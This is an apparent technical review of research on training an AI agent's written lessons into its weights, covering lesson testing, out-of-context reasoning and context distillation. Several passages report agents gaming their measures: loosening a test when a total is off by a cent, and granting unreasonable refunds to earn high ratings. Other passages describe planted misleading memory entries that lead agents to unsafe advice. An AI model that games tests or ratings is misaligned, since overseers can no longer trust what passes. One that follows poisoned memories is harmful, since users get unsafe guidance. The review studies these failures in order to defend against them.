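In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. They then gave seven models a new request for which the shortcut was wrong. In one case, a medical agent whose history showed reassurance working well told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. The models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories, this rate measures how readily models follow them, not how often real agents produce them.

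A simulation of 100 customer service conversations shows how an agent could learn a bad lesson. Shao and colleagues checked the agent every ten rounds, and its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. This was a single simulation with one model, Qwen2.5-72B, but it suggests that a playbook that recently passed a check may need another before training.

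Telling the models to treat the histories as references, not rules, lowered the unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later assessed newer models and also found that such reminders gave only superficial protection. After training, the lessons are no longer in the prompt for a reminder to refer to.

People can also plant misleading entries, which need not be obviously false. For *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) built memories in which the misleading entries were mostly accurate but left out a warning or generalised too far. The benchmark has 108 question-answering cases, on topics such as health and finance, and 83 cases in which the agent carries out a workflow with tools. Each case has three rounds, and the agent's response in one round becomes a memory for the next. In some runs, a simulated user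 also praises risky shortcuts and complains about caution.

Averaged over nine models and both kinds of case, about 76% of first-round responses showed the unsafe behaviour being tested. By the third round, the rate was 80% without a biased user and 88% with one. In a control without memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round rate on the questions fell from 67.0% to 27.3%, so the planted entries caused much of its unsafe behaviour there. But on the workflows, Qwen3-32B failed 78.3% of cases without memory and 77.1% with it, so the planted entries can hardly have caused those failures.

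Xie and colleagues also let the agents correct their own memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round rate fell from 67.0% to 19.0% on the questions, where agents could also search the web, and from 74.7% to 54.2% on the workflows, where they could only edit the memory. The questions and workflows differ in other ways, but an agent probably reviews its playbook better when it can check the entries against outside information.

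### Testing lessons by leaving them out at random

An agent's own opinion of a lesson is poor evidence because the agent never sees how the same attempt would have gone without the lesson. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from AppWorld, the benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. An agent that was told only whether it had passed or failed wrote a rule to always supply an answer when ending a task. Many of the tasks should end without an answer, and supplying one makes the attempt fail. But the agent tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. With this rule and related ones in its prompt, it succeeded in 25.0% of practice attempts, compared with 53.9% without them.

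Whole playbooks vary just as much. In another AppWorld setting, the same model wrote three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders. With each one in its prompt, the model scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 respectively, compared with 78.4 without a playbook.

Pham and colleagues therefore test lessons with a randomised experiment. They group the lessons into eight blocks by similarity. Before each practice attempt, the software tosses a coin for every block to decide whether it goes into the prompt. Afterwards, they fit a regression:

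y = αₓ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θ₈z₈ + error

Here y is the success of an attempt, αₓ accounts for the difficulty of task x, and zⱼ is 1 if block j was in the prompt and 0 if it wasn't. The coefficient θⱼ estimates how much block j changes success, averaged over the combinations of other blocks that appeared with it. The comparison is fair because the coin tosses ensure that attempts with and without a block otherwise differ only by chance.

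A simplified version for the coding agent has two blocks and 400 practice bugs of similar difficulty. Block A contains the advice to run the failing test first, and Block B contains the advice to loosen a test when a total is off by a cent. An attempt succeeds if the code passes a separate set of tests that the agent can't see.

| | Without block B | With block B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without block A | 50 of 100 succeed | 42 of 100 succeed |
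| With block A | 64 of 100 succeed | 48 of 100 succeed |

With block A, the agent succeeds in 112 of 200 attempts (56%), and without it in 92 of 200 (46%), so the estimated effect of A is +10 points. For block B, the success rate is 45% with it and 57% without it, so the estimated effect is −12 points. The team should keep A and drop B. If it had only compared the whole playbook with no playbook, it would have seen success rates of 48% with the playbook and 50% without it, and might have dropped both blocks.

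Each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true effect of block A could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 20 points. A single lesson that improves success by 2 points would need about 10,000 attempts for its effect to stand out as clearly. Pham and colleagues therefore test blocks, but a block that helps overall can still contain a harmful lesson. A team that plans to train on a block should read every lesson in it and, if possible, split the block and test again.

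In the full method, Pham and colleagues build three playbooks and keep the blocks with positive effects from each, up to 40% of the playbook's length. They then test the shortened playbooks, the complete ones and no playbook on fresh practice attempts, and use whichever scores best. Over 19 combinations of memory system, model and benchmark, the method averaged 66.9, compared with 55.5 for complete playbooks, 54.1 for no playbook and 53.8 for lessons the agent chose by its own judgement.

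Most of that improvement doesn't depend on sorting the blocks, since picking the best complete playbook, or none, by measured success already gave 66.4. Sorting mattered more for playbooks that had grown for longer, where it added 3.1 points on average. It should matter even more for training, because a team needs to know which lessons to train in, not just which file to use.

A randomised test can only be as good as its measure of success, so a lesson that an agent learned by trying to raise a score needs to be tested against a different measure. If success in the example meant passing the project's own tests, block B would probably look excellent, because a loosened test is easier to pass. The refund habit would also be kept if the measure were customer ratings.

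### Playbooks that help one agent and harm another

The effect of a lesson also depends on which model reads it. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, playbooks raised a 27-billion-parameter model's average score on a shopping benchmark from 44.4 to 60.3, but lowered a 9-billion-parameter model's average from 43.8 to 32.4. Each model had written its own playbooks, so the smaller one may have written worse advice, been worse at using advice, or both.

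In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) built playbooks from one model's attempts and reused them unchanged with other models or on other tasks. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the playbooks raised success by as much as 23.6 points when models always chose their most likely next token, with the largest gains for larger models. When models chose tokens with a little randomness, one playbook that had helped a small model harmed its performance instead.

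The results were much weaker on a customer service benchmark with airline, retail and telecom tasks. Of 135 combinations of playbook, model and domain, only one had an effect that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, a gain of 9.7 points. On average, a playbook did 1.7 points better in the domain it came from than in the other domains. Many of the individual effects may be real but too small to detect.

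In one combination, a telecom playbook lowered a small model's success on airline tasks from 15.6% to 8.7%. With general advice of the same length, the success rate was 14.4%, so the playbook's content probably caused the harm, not the longer prompt. On one of these tasks, the agent copied a step from the telecom complaint procedure and sent the customer an unnecessary certificate. Lin and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases aren't evidence of how common such mistakes are.

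Sometimes only the running conditions change between writing a lesson and using it. Lin and colleagues took a playbook for web research, written from attempts with a context window of 32,000 tokens, and gave it to a model with a window of 128,000. The number of searches per question rose from 5.9 to 15.7, and the share of trajectories that repeated an identical search rose from 17.3% to 39.3%, which measuring accuracy alone would not have shown.

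Before training a lesson in, a team should therefore test it on the model it plans to train, under the conditions that model will work in. A good result in the web shop is weak support for training in a lesson that will affect the model's work on every other project.

### A procedure for admitting a lesson

Tang and colleagues propose an entry test for an agent's written memory that would also suit training. Every lesson must have a condition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way to check that effect. The agent adopts the lesson temporarily and attempts three sets of tasks: 8 where the lesson should help, 16 designed to reveal where it goes too far, and 16 that the agent could already solve. By default, the lesson passes if it improves success on the first set by at least 3 points, fails on no more than 5% of the second, and lowers success on the third by no more than 1 point.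 If the failures have something in common, the agent may narrow the condition once and try again.

In one run, 104 of 380 lessons passed the entry test. Another 101 failed it despite meeting its requirement for improvement, so a team that checked only for improvement would have accepted them too. Those 101 lessons went wrong on 22.8% of the tasks designed to catch them. When Tang and colleagues left out the tasks that reveal overreach, the share of harmful lessons among those accepted rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

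For training, sixteen such tasks are too few. A lesson that goes wrong in 17% of similar situations still has a 5% chance of getting through sixteen independent ones without a failure. That may be acceptable for a line of text that anyone can delete, but a lesson in the weights deserves a harder test. For the coding agent, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Write down the condition, the behaviour and the source. The rule might become "When a bug report comes with a failing test that runs in a few minutes, run it before you edit the code", followed by the trajectories that prompted it. Reject any lesson that rests on text from a stranger or a web page until someone has confirmed it independently.
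2. Decide whether it suits the weights. It should be useful across many projects and depend only on things that the model can see.
3. Look for counterexamples in old trajectories. These should include attempts in which the agent edited first and succeeded, as well as those in which it ran the test first and failed anyway.
4. Run a randomised test on the model that will be trained, with bugs from several projects. Measure success with tests that the agent can't see or change, and also record how often it runs the failing test first and how long it takes.
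5. Try to make the lesson fail. Give the agent a spelling correction, a three-hour test suite and a bug with no test. Repeat some tasks that it already handles well, along with harmful requests that it should refuse.
6. If the lesson fails only in situations that someone can describe, narrow the condition and test it on new cases. The old ones suggested the new wording, so they can't test it fairly. If it fails again, keep it out of the training data and decide separately whether it should stay in the playbook.
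7. Save the test cases for use after training, and include trajectories in which the agent consults its playbook or loads a skill. The model will still need to look up whatever the team has decided not to train in.

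## Training on the text of the rules

The simplest way to train a playbook into a model is to fine-tune the model on the playbook's text, which requires no trajectories or teacher model. Anderson's theory of human skill, which distinguishes facts from procedures, predicts that this will achieve little. *Think with Skills* (2026) applies that distinction to agents that work from written guidance. Experiments mostly support Anderson's prediction, but they also show how to make training on the text more effective.

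### Predicting a rule and obeying it

When a team fine-tunes its coding agent on the sentence "Run the failing test before you edit the code", the loss depends only on how well the model predicts those words. The loss would be just as low if the agent became no more likely, or even less likely, to run the test first when given a bug report.

Training a model on the text of its rules could still make it follow them as a side effect, because the same weights produce both the text and the actions. But Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that models usually fail to pick up information that is irrelevant to the current task but useful for a later one. Rats can pick up such information. In classic experiments, rats that weren't hungry ignored the food in a maze, but ran straight to it when they were hungry later. A language model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle"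 gets better at answering "Who did Plato teach?" but not "Who taught Aristotle?", although it can answer both when the sentence is in its prompt.

More formally, a training example consists of an input x, a task t and the correct output f(x, t). The model may also be able to produce f(x, t′), the correct output for another task t′, when x is in its prompt. The claim is that training on f(x, t) does not, in general, enable the model to produce f(x, t′) without x in its prompt. For the coding agent, x is the rule, t is writing the rule down, and t′ is fixing a bug in the way the rule describes.

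### Chatbots described but never shown

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether models act on descriptions from their training data, an ability they called out-of-context reasoning. They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3 on one-sentence descriptions of them, for example that Pangolin answers in German. No training text showed any of the seven doing its task. Each test prompt named a chatbot and asked a question, and the model had to answer as that chatbot without writing out any reasoning.

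After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model did the right task at most 6% of the time, up from 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. With 300 different paraphrases of each description, it reached 17%. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked, so acting on the descriptions was harder than recalling them.

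In another version, the prompt mentioned only the company behind the chatbot, and separate documents linked the company to the chatbot's name. The best model scored 9%. This test is closer to what a team wants from a trained lesson, because an ordinary bug report doesn't name the rule that applies to it.

These models are old and had no training in following instructions, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Later work, summarised in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), found that models can even infer a concept from scattered examples that don't individually identify it. Fine-tuning on descriptions of a chatbot is an early form of synthetic document training, which developers now use with documents about an AI's constitution.

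Training on descriptions can also have effects that do not appear in an initial test. Berglund and colleagues took a small model trained on the chatbot descriptions and trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for positive film reviews and a much larger reward for writing in German. The prompt was in English and mentioned Pangolin. The model soon wrote in German 88% of the time, while a model trained without the Pangolin descriptions never discovered the larger reward. The descriptions had apparently made German likely enough to occur during reinforcement learning and be amplified.

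### Programming by Backprop

If models don't automatically turn instructions into behaviour, perhaps they can learn to. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, test this by giving a model practice with some instructions and then training it on the text of others. (Backprop is short for backpropagation, the method that works out how to change each weight.) They use two losses:

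declarative loss = − log p(s | c)

execution loss = − log p(y | c, x)

Here s is the text of an instruction, c is a context that points to it (such as its name), x is an input, and y is the correct output. One of the invented Python functions, Blaankle, doubles a number and returns the absolute value. The declarative loss trains the model to write the code for Blaankle. The execution loss trains it to answer 6 when asked for the result of Blaankle on −3.

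The researchers divide the instructions into a practice set, which comes with 30 worked examples per instruction, and a held-out set, which appears in training only as text. They then train in one of two orders:

| Curriculum | First stage | Second stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proactive | Text and worked examples of the practice set | Text of the held-out set |
| Retroactive | Text of both sets | Worked examples of the practice set |

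In the proactive order, the model learns how instructions relate to behaviour before it is trained on the new instructions. In the retroactive order, it learns the text of all the instructions first, then practises some of them. This practice is meant to help it use the others too.

There were four sets of tasks:

- **Random arithmetic:** invented functions like Blaankle, with loops, conditions and arithmetic. The practice and held-out sets each had 100.
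- **Leetcode:** programs that solve problems from a competitive programming site, with 500 for practice and 100 held out.
- **Ciphers:** three new variants of well-known ciphers, all held out. The Leetcode programs served as practice.
- **Grammars:** 200 artificial grammars, half of them held out. The model had to write sentences that a named grammar allows, and a parser checked them.

On random arithmetic, untrained models scored zero because they had no information about what the functions did. After either stage of the proactive curriculum alone, models could run few or none of the held-out programs correctly. After both stages, Qwen3-14B ran them correctly 37% of the time, although its training included no examples of those programs being run. On the grammars, either stage alone did about as well as stringing together random words, while the full curriculum did far better. Models could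 already solve many of the Leetcode tasks, but the full proactive curriculum still gave the best results. The retroactive curriculum did no better on Leetcode than training on the practice examples alone.

Rules in the prompt remained more reliable than rules in the weights. The trained models did better when they wrote out the intermediate steps than when they had to answer immediately, though larger models sometimes succeeded without them. Some could combine two functions they had learned separately, but only GPT-4o, the largest model tested, could do so without writing out the steps.

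Several choices in the training made a difference:

- **Varied phrasing.** The researchers used 20 templates for introducing an instruction, such as different ways of requesting the program. This variety proved essential, much as paraphrases did in the chatbot experiments.
- **Code or plain language.** Models learned the functions better from Python than from equivalent English descriptions, with a smaller gap for larger models. English is more ambiguous, and models have also seen a great deal of code. Most playbooks are in plain language, so this result is discouraging for them.
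- **Reinforcement learning or SFT.** In the second stage of the retroactive curriculum, SFT first led the model to memorise the practice examples, and the ability to run held-out programs came later. Reinforcement learning produced that ability sooner and more reliably, possibly because the model was learning from its own attempts.
- **Separate stages or one mixture.** Mixing all the data together worked nearly as well when each held-out program appeared many times. With few copies it was less efficient, probably because text that comes early is partly wasted on a model that hasn't yet learned what to do with it.

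After the first stage of the proactive curriculum, training on the text of a new function worked as well as training on up to 100 examples of it running. The models on both sides of this comparison had already been through the first stage, and Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the work it takes has to be spread over later instructions. For random arithmetic, that stage used 3,000 examples, 30 for each of 100 functions. If each new instruction then saves 100 examples, a team needs 30 instructions to make up for the 3,000. A team with a single lesson would do better to collect the 100 examples. The text also matched the examples at a modest level of accuracy, so one instruction might not replace 100 examples for a team that needs its agent to follow a rule nearly every time.

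The cipher experiment suggests a better use for the text of a rule, which is to counter bias in the training examples. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on examples that mostly used a few shifts of the alphabet, it did worse on other shifts. Training on the cipher's code instead gave more even results across shifts, and training on both worked best. A team whose trajectories all come from one web shop might similarly add the text of the rule to its training data.

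To apply the proactive curriculum to the coding agent, the team would first train it on other working rules together with trajectories that follow them, then on many documents that state the rule about failing tests. But every question in these experiments named the function or grammar to use. A bug report doesn't name the rule to follow, so the agent would also have to recognise that the rule applies, which these experiments didn't test.

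### Spelling out what a rule implies

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning more directly. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that required it to reverse or combine the facts. Most of the facts used nonsense words, so the model couldn't already know them.

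The biggest difference between fine-tuning and prompting came on facts about fictional celebrities. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name before the description, the model was almost never right when it had to choose the name from the description. With the same sentences in its prompt, it was nearly always right. The gap was smaller for a large set of connected facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, where other facts could support the reversed conclusion. Either way, the model struggled with questions about categories for which it had been given only the parent category.

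In a preliminary experiment on procedures, which are closer to an agent's lessons, the model had to learn an invented operation on mathematical expressions from worked examples. With few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them, but fine-tuning kept improving as the number of examples grew.

The proposed remedy is to have a model read the training data in its prompt, write out what follows from it, and add these inferences to the data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as putting the facts in the prompt, and often better. For the rule about failing tests, the added text might state what the agent should do first with a given bug report, or explain why a particular trajectory broke the rule. The inferences must cover the ways the agent will use the rule, since the model may not connect the rule to those uses itself. The experiments used only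 one family of models, and nonsense words may have made some of the tasks artificially hard.

Explanations of specific events seem to affect behaviour more than rules stated on their own. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent attempt a task and then explain which decision mattered, what the evidence was, and when the lesson should apply. They trained the agent to predict these explanations with the record of the attempt in its prompt, computing the loss only on the explanations. After 20 updates, Qwen3.5-4B solved 49.2% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2%, with no stored explanations in its prompt. Reinforcement learning took much longer and reached 48.0% after 40 updates, only about six fewer tasks.

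This is compatible with the argument that predicting advice doesn't teach a model to follow it. An agent can memorise a bare rule without relating it to anything, but to predict an explanation, it has to connect the advice with the actions and results in front of it. The content of the explanations also mattered. When Light and colleagues asked the agent to explain how it could have solved a task more directly, its later attempts took 13.1% fewer turns than after standard training. They warn that the method can reinforce explanations that are plausible but wrong.

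### Business policies with nested conditions

Companies give customer service agents long policy documents, which can reach about 50,000 tokens. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SkillCore, tried to train such documents into models. They distinguish four kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Airline example | Extra training text |
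| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | A refund takes 5 to 7 business days | None |
| Behavioural | Get the customer's explicit consent before changing a booking | Examples of the right behaviour |
| Simple conditional | Cancel a trip only if the customer hasn't flown yet | Simulated cases |
| Complex conditional | The number of free bags depends on both membership level and cabin class | Simulated cases, in large numbers |

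All four kinds also get paraphrases and questions with answers.

To find out what makes a policy hard to follow, they built a program that generates artificial policies and tasks. It varies four kinds of complexity:

- **Environment:** how many databases the agent has to use.
- **Task:** how many types of task the policy defines, and how many values the agent must work out for each.
- **Workflow:** how deeply the policy nests one condition inside another.
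- **Query:** what special demands the user makes. The researchers left this one uncontrolled in their main experiments.

When the policy was in the prompt, the number of databases had little effect on success, more complex tasks lowered it gradually, and more deeply nested conditions lowered it sharply. Qwen3-32B completed 82% of requests under a policy with five types of task and one level of conditions, but 53% with three levels.

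The training recipe has four steps:

1. The model that is going to learn the policy sorts its rules into the four kinds.
2. The same model helps generate the extra text, in which a short policy number replaces the document. Each conditional rule gets about 5,000 simulated cases, for example customers with different memberships and numbers of bags.
3. The team trains the model to predict all of this text, including the questions, along with some full trajectories.
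4. SFT on the trajectories follows, with the loss covering only the agent's reasoning and actions.

At test time, the prompt contains the policy number but not the policy. The table shows the percentage of requests completed under policies with five types of task, after SFT on 1,000 or 30,000 trajectories.

| Model and levels of conditions | Policy in prompt | SFT only, 1,000 | Full recipe, 1,000 | SFT only, 30,000 | Full recipe, 30,000 |
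| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, one level | 7 | 4 | 57 | 98 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, three levels | 1 | 0 | 36 | 52 | 85 |
| Qwen3-32B, one level | 82 | 3 | 44 | 78 | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B, three levels | 53 | 1 | 16 | 36 | 47 |

The extra text helped most when trajectories were scarce or the conditions were deeply nested. Qwen2.5-32B could hardly use the policy in its prompt, so training raised its score greatly. After training, Qwen3-32B only came close to the score it got with the policy in its prompt. Since the policies are arbitrary, an untrained model without them would presumably score near zero. On that assumption, Qwen3-32B's retained gain after 30,000 trajectories was about 0.98 with one level of conditions and 0.89 with three. It did better when it learned from its own reasoning instead of prepared reasoning, reaching 58% with three levels.

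Rules with nested conditions are the hardest to train into a model's weights. Qwen3-32B also struggled with them when they were in its prompt, so much of the difficulty is in applying them at all. The rule about failing tests is easy by comparison. It would become harder if the team added exceptions for slow test suites, spelling corrections and bugs without a test, and gave each exception its own conditions.

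It's unclear how much the wording of the policy contributes, because no version of the experiment trained on the wording alone. The simulated cases are closer to worked examples than to rules. After training on 30,000 trajectories, removing these cases lowered Qwen3-32B's score with three levels of conditions from 47% to 44%, still above the 36% from SFT alone. The remaining text therefore seems to help, but it includes demonstrations and an extra pass over the trajectories as well as paraphrases. All the results come from single runs.

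Liu and colleagues also tried the recipe on the retail policy from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, using only 282 trajectories that the model had produced itself. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 31 of 115 tasks (27.0%) with the policy in its prompt, 27 (23.5%) after SFT alone and 33 (28.7%) after the full recipe. These differences could easily be due to chance. The prompts did become about 35% shorter.

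As the number of training trajectories rose from 1,000 to 30,000, Qwen3-32B got better at following the policy with three levels of conditions but worse at answering questions about it. Its success rate rose from 16% to 47%, while its score on the questions fell from 59 to 13 out of 100. The untrained model scored 76 on the questions with the policy in its prompt.

The trained model also adapted poorly to policy changes. The model completed at most 25% of requests when the prompt listed amendments. It completed at most 8% when the prompt contained a completely different policy, compared with 53% for the untrained model with a policy in its prompt. Its score on a general test of instruction following hardly changed, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

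## Training on actions taken with the rules in view

A document that states a rule leaves the model to work out how to follow it. A trajectory shows this directly, and an agent that obeys a rule in its prompt can produce as many trajectories as a team needs. Context distillation can use them to train a student model that doesn't have the rule in its prompt. Researchers call the method off-policy when the student trains on text written by the teacher, the model that does have the rule in its prompt.

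### From playbook to training data

For the rule about failing tests, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Collect bug reports from many projects. Some should have no failing test, or a test suite that takes hours.
2. Put the lessons in the teacher's prompt and let it work. On the discount bug, the teacher runs the failing test, reads an error that points to the rounding helper, and edits the helper.
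3. Discard trajectories in which the fix fails a hidden test or the teacher misapplies a lesson.
4. Delete the lessons from the prompt of each remaining trajectory.
5. Train the student on these examples with SFT, computing the loss only on the teacher's reasoning and actions.
6. Give the student new bug reports without the lessons, and check whether it runs the failing test first.

The variety in step 1 matters because the student never sees the rule or its exceptions. If every example opens with a test run, the student can't learn from the data whether the rule is "run the failing test when it is quick" or "always start with a test run". The examples must include cases where the teacher skips a test suite because it takes three hours, so that the student can learn to do the same.

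### Why this amounts to ordinary fine-tuning

For a single choice, SFT on the teacher's actions lowers forward KL. Gou and colleagues show that the same holds for whole trajectories. Let hₜ be everything in the trajectory up to step t, aₜ the next action, and c the lessons. The teacher takes the action with probability T(aₜ | hₜ, c) and the student with probability S(aₜ | hₜ). The environment then responds, for example with test output, with probability E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ). The probability of a whole trajectory is a product over its steps:

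Teacher: P = Π T(aₜ | hₜ, c) · E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Student: Q = Π S(aₜ | hₜ) · E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Forward KL is the average of ln(P/Q) over the teacher's trajectories. The test output depends on what the agent did, whatever its prompt contained, so E is the same in both products and cancels:

KL(P ‖ Q) = average of Σ [ ln T(aₜ | hₜ, c) − ln S(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Training the student can't change the T term, which leaves only the average of −Σ ln S(aₜ | hₜ), the cross-entropy. This is the SFT loss on the teacher's actions, so ordinary SFT is enough for step 5.

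In the running example, the teacher runs the test first in 80 of 100 attempts and edits first in the other 20. If the student runs the test first with probability q, its average loss on that choice is

L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 1.86 at the student's starting value of 0.1, falls to its minimum of 0.50 at 0.8, and rises to 0.64 at 0.95. The student therefore learns to break the rule as often as the teacher did. If the team discards the 20 attempts that edited first, the loss becomes −ln q, which falls until q reaches 1. That trains a firmer habit than the written rule produced. It would also train the student to apply the rule too broadly if some of the discarded attempts were spelling corrections, where editing first was right.

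SFT uses only the token the teacher sampled at each position. A team can instead train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, but this takes much more memory. In six text games, Gou and colleagues found no clear advantage to matching the full distributions. The average retained gain was 84.2% with sampled tokens and 82.0% with full distributions.

### Early experiments

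Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation in 2021 to train a prompt into a model's weights. The prompt was about 4,600 words long and consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. The training text came from a large existing collection rather than from the teacher model. The teacher made predictions on this text with the prompt placed before each passage, and the student learned to match them. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many tests, though people who compared their answers preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

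Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, had the teacher write the answers. For ten language tasks, the teacher's prompt contained a task description, two good examples and two bad ones, while the student saw only the input. The student's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher scored 43.4, so the retained gain was 0.75. Snell and colleagues compare the process to typing a friend's phone number until it becomes a habit, which is similar to Anderson's example of calling Mary.

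Another of their experiments shows how a student can learn the wrong cue. They trained a model to perform one of four tasks depending on a number in its prompt, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. In one version, each number appeared only with the kind of text that its task used. The model then scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, so it was mostly relying on the text instead of the number. When every number appeared with every kind of text, the scores were 70% and 16%. A coding agent could similarly learn to run the test first only when the bug report looks like one from a web shop.

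Snell and colleagues' method can also remove the teacher's reasoning, so that the student learns to give the answer directly. An agent often needs its reasoning, but that reasoning can refer to the deleted lessons. A student trained on "my playbook says to run the failing test first" may cite a playbook that isn't in its prompt. Gou and colleagues saw something similar in a model they trained on a detective game. With no record of earlier games in its prompt, the model avoided a restaurant because "I died there in previous attempts". The advice was sound for that game, but on a new project a model might cite experience it never had. Checking edited trajectories for references to missing text, as SkillCore does, should help.

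### Learning from recorded attempts

A team can also distil what an agent has learned without first writing it down as lessons. In Experience Distillation, Gou and colleagues put a record of earlier attempts at a task in the teacher's prompt. The obvious approach, letting the teacher attempt each task many more times, is slow and expensive if each attempt requires running slow tests or asking a person for feedback.

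A language model could simulate the environment instead, but its errors mislead the teacher. In the detective game, the simulator responded to the command "dance" with a message that dancing was impossible, but awarded ten points for it. The teacher inferred that silly actions earn points and tried singing.

One-step branching avoids the problem by prompting the teacher for a single action at each point of a recorded attempt. Suppose the coding agent opened the discount function, changed a line and then ran the test. The software goes back to the point just after the bug report, gives the teacher the whole record, and prompts it for the next action. The teacher outputs an action that would run the test. The software saves this action as a training target but never executes it. It then does the same for the point after the agent opened the discount function, and so on to the end of the record.

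Saving each choice as a separate example would repeat the same history many times, so Gou and colleagues pack them into one sequence:

observation, teacher's action, recorded action, next observation, teacher's action, recorded action, …

Labels mark each action as recorded or the teacher's, and the loss counts only the teacher's. Each observation is the response to the recorded action, because the teacher's actions were never carried out. The loss differs slightly from the one derived above, because the teacher's later choices can depend on its earlier ones. On the six games, packing replaced 4,096 examples with 128 sequences and cut the total time by more than a factor of ten without lowering the average score.

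On five games, one-step branching retained 83.8% of the gain on average. Letting the teacher take two actions, with a simulated response in between, retained 57.3%, although it did better on one game.

How well the teacher chooses also depends on what it reads and how long it reasons. Gou and colleagues first condense each record, which can be long and repetitive. Hao and colleagues have the teacher rewrite only the part of an attempt that went wrong, and they got worse results when the teacher read the whole raw record instead of a short hint extracted from that record. Both examples suggest that writing a lesson down is useful even when the text will never appear in the final prompt. Asking the teacher to reason at length also helped, raising the retained gain on the detective game from 34.9% to 72.5%.

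### How much the weights kept

For each of 749 software tasks, Gou and colleagues ran 8 to 12 separate series of up to ten attempts. Each attempt started with the record of the previous ones and their edits still in the code. They kept one series per task, chosen at random from those that ended in an accepted fix after at least one rejection. The average record had about 60 turns and 82,000 tokens. In the text games, which restarted after each attempt, a record covered 6 to 12 attempts.

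The percentages below are either the share of software tasks solved on one try or the share solved at least once in ten tries. Game scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Software, one try | Software, ten tries | Six text games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, no record | 5.3% | 31.9% | 18.5 |
| Untrained, record in prompt | 76.4% | 86.4% | 45.6 |
| SFT on the records | 8.0% | 39.8% | 17.8 |
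| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 80.9% | 43.8 |

On one try, distillation kept 46.1 of the 71.1 points that the record added (64.8%), while SFT on the records kept 2.7 (3.8%). In the games, distillation kept 93.4% of the gain, and SFT left the model slightly worse than before.

With ten tries, the same calculation for distillation on the software tasks gives 90%. The trained model can produce most of the fixes, but not on every try. For a team that wants a dependable habit, the figure for one try matters more.

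Reinforcement learning did much worse than distillation on the same software tasks. It reached 17.7% after about 505 attempts per task, 9.6 times as many as collecting the records took. It had to find each fix through its own scored attempts, while distillation started from records that already contained a fix.

### Why copying old attempts fails

SFT and distillation used the same records, so the large gap between them most likely arises because SFT raises the probability of every action in a record, and most of the attempts in a record are failures. When the trained model is given the task again, it starts from the bug report alone. In the record, the bug report is followed by a failed first attempt, so SFT teaches the model to start that way. The successful actions come much later, after several rejections that won't be in the context when the model starts afresh.

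The last attempt alone may not be a good example either. In one task, a button in MapStore2, a web application for maps, failed to remove a filter. Reviewing software rejected the first five attempts. The fifth made the button send a reset, and the sixth made the rest of the program act on it. The fix needed both changes, but the sixth attempt started from code that already included the fifth's change, so a model trained to copy only the sixth would learn half the fix.

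Distillation changes the target at every point. At the first step, the teacher has already read how the record ends, so it can choose an action that the agent found only on its sixth attempt. The amount of training text doesn't explain the difference, because distillation retained 31.8% even when the teacher's text was 17% as long as the records.

This explanation of why SFT fails is an inference from the structure of the records. Running SFT on complete, successful fixes made from the original code would help test it.

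Of four excerpts from the teacher's training text for the MapStore2 task, two matched the accepted fix and two returned to ideas that the reviewing software had already rejected. The model trained on the teacher's text still fixed the bug in all ten tries, while the untrained model and the one trained on the raw records never did. Gou and colleagues chose this task as an illustration, so it isn't typical of the 749 tasks.

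### New tasks, repeated cycles and cost

The main test reused the tasks in the records, so new tasks are a better guide to whether the model learned anything general.

On 494 new tasks, the share solved on one try rose from 4.62% to 8.84%, a gain of about 21 tasks. The gain was almost the same for tasks from repositories in the records (4.49% to 8.80%) as for tasks from other repositories (4.72% to 8.87%), so knowledge of particular repositories probably contributed little. The model may have learned better working habits. It may also have learned to reason for longer, since the teacher had instructions to do that.

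These results could understate what a playbook would achieve, because the records describe particular repairs rather than general rules. They're still a reason to be careful with the 64.8% figure.

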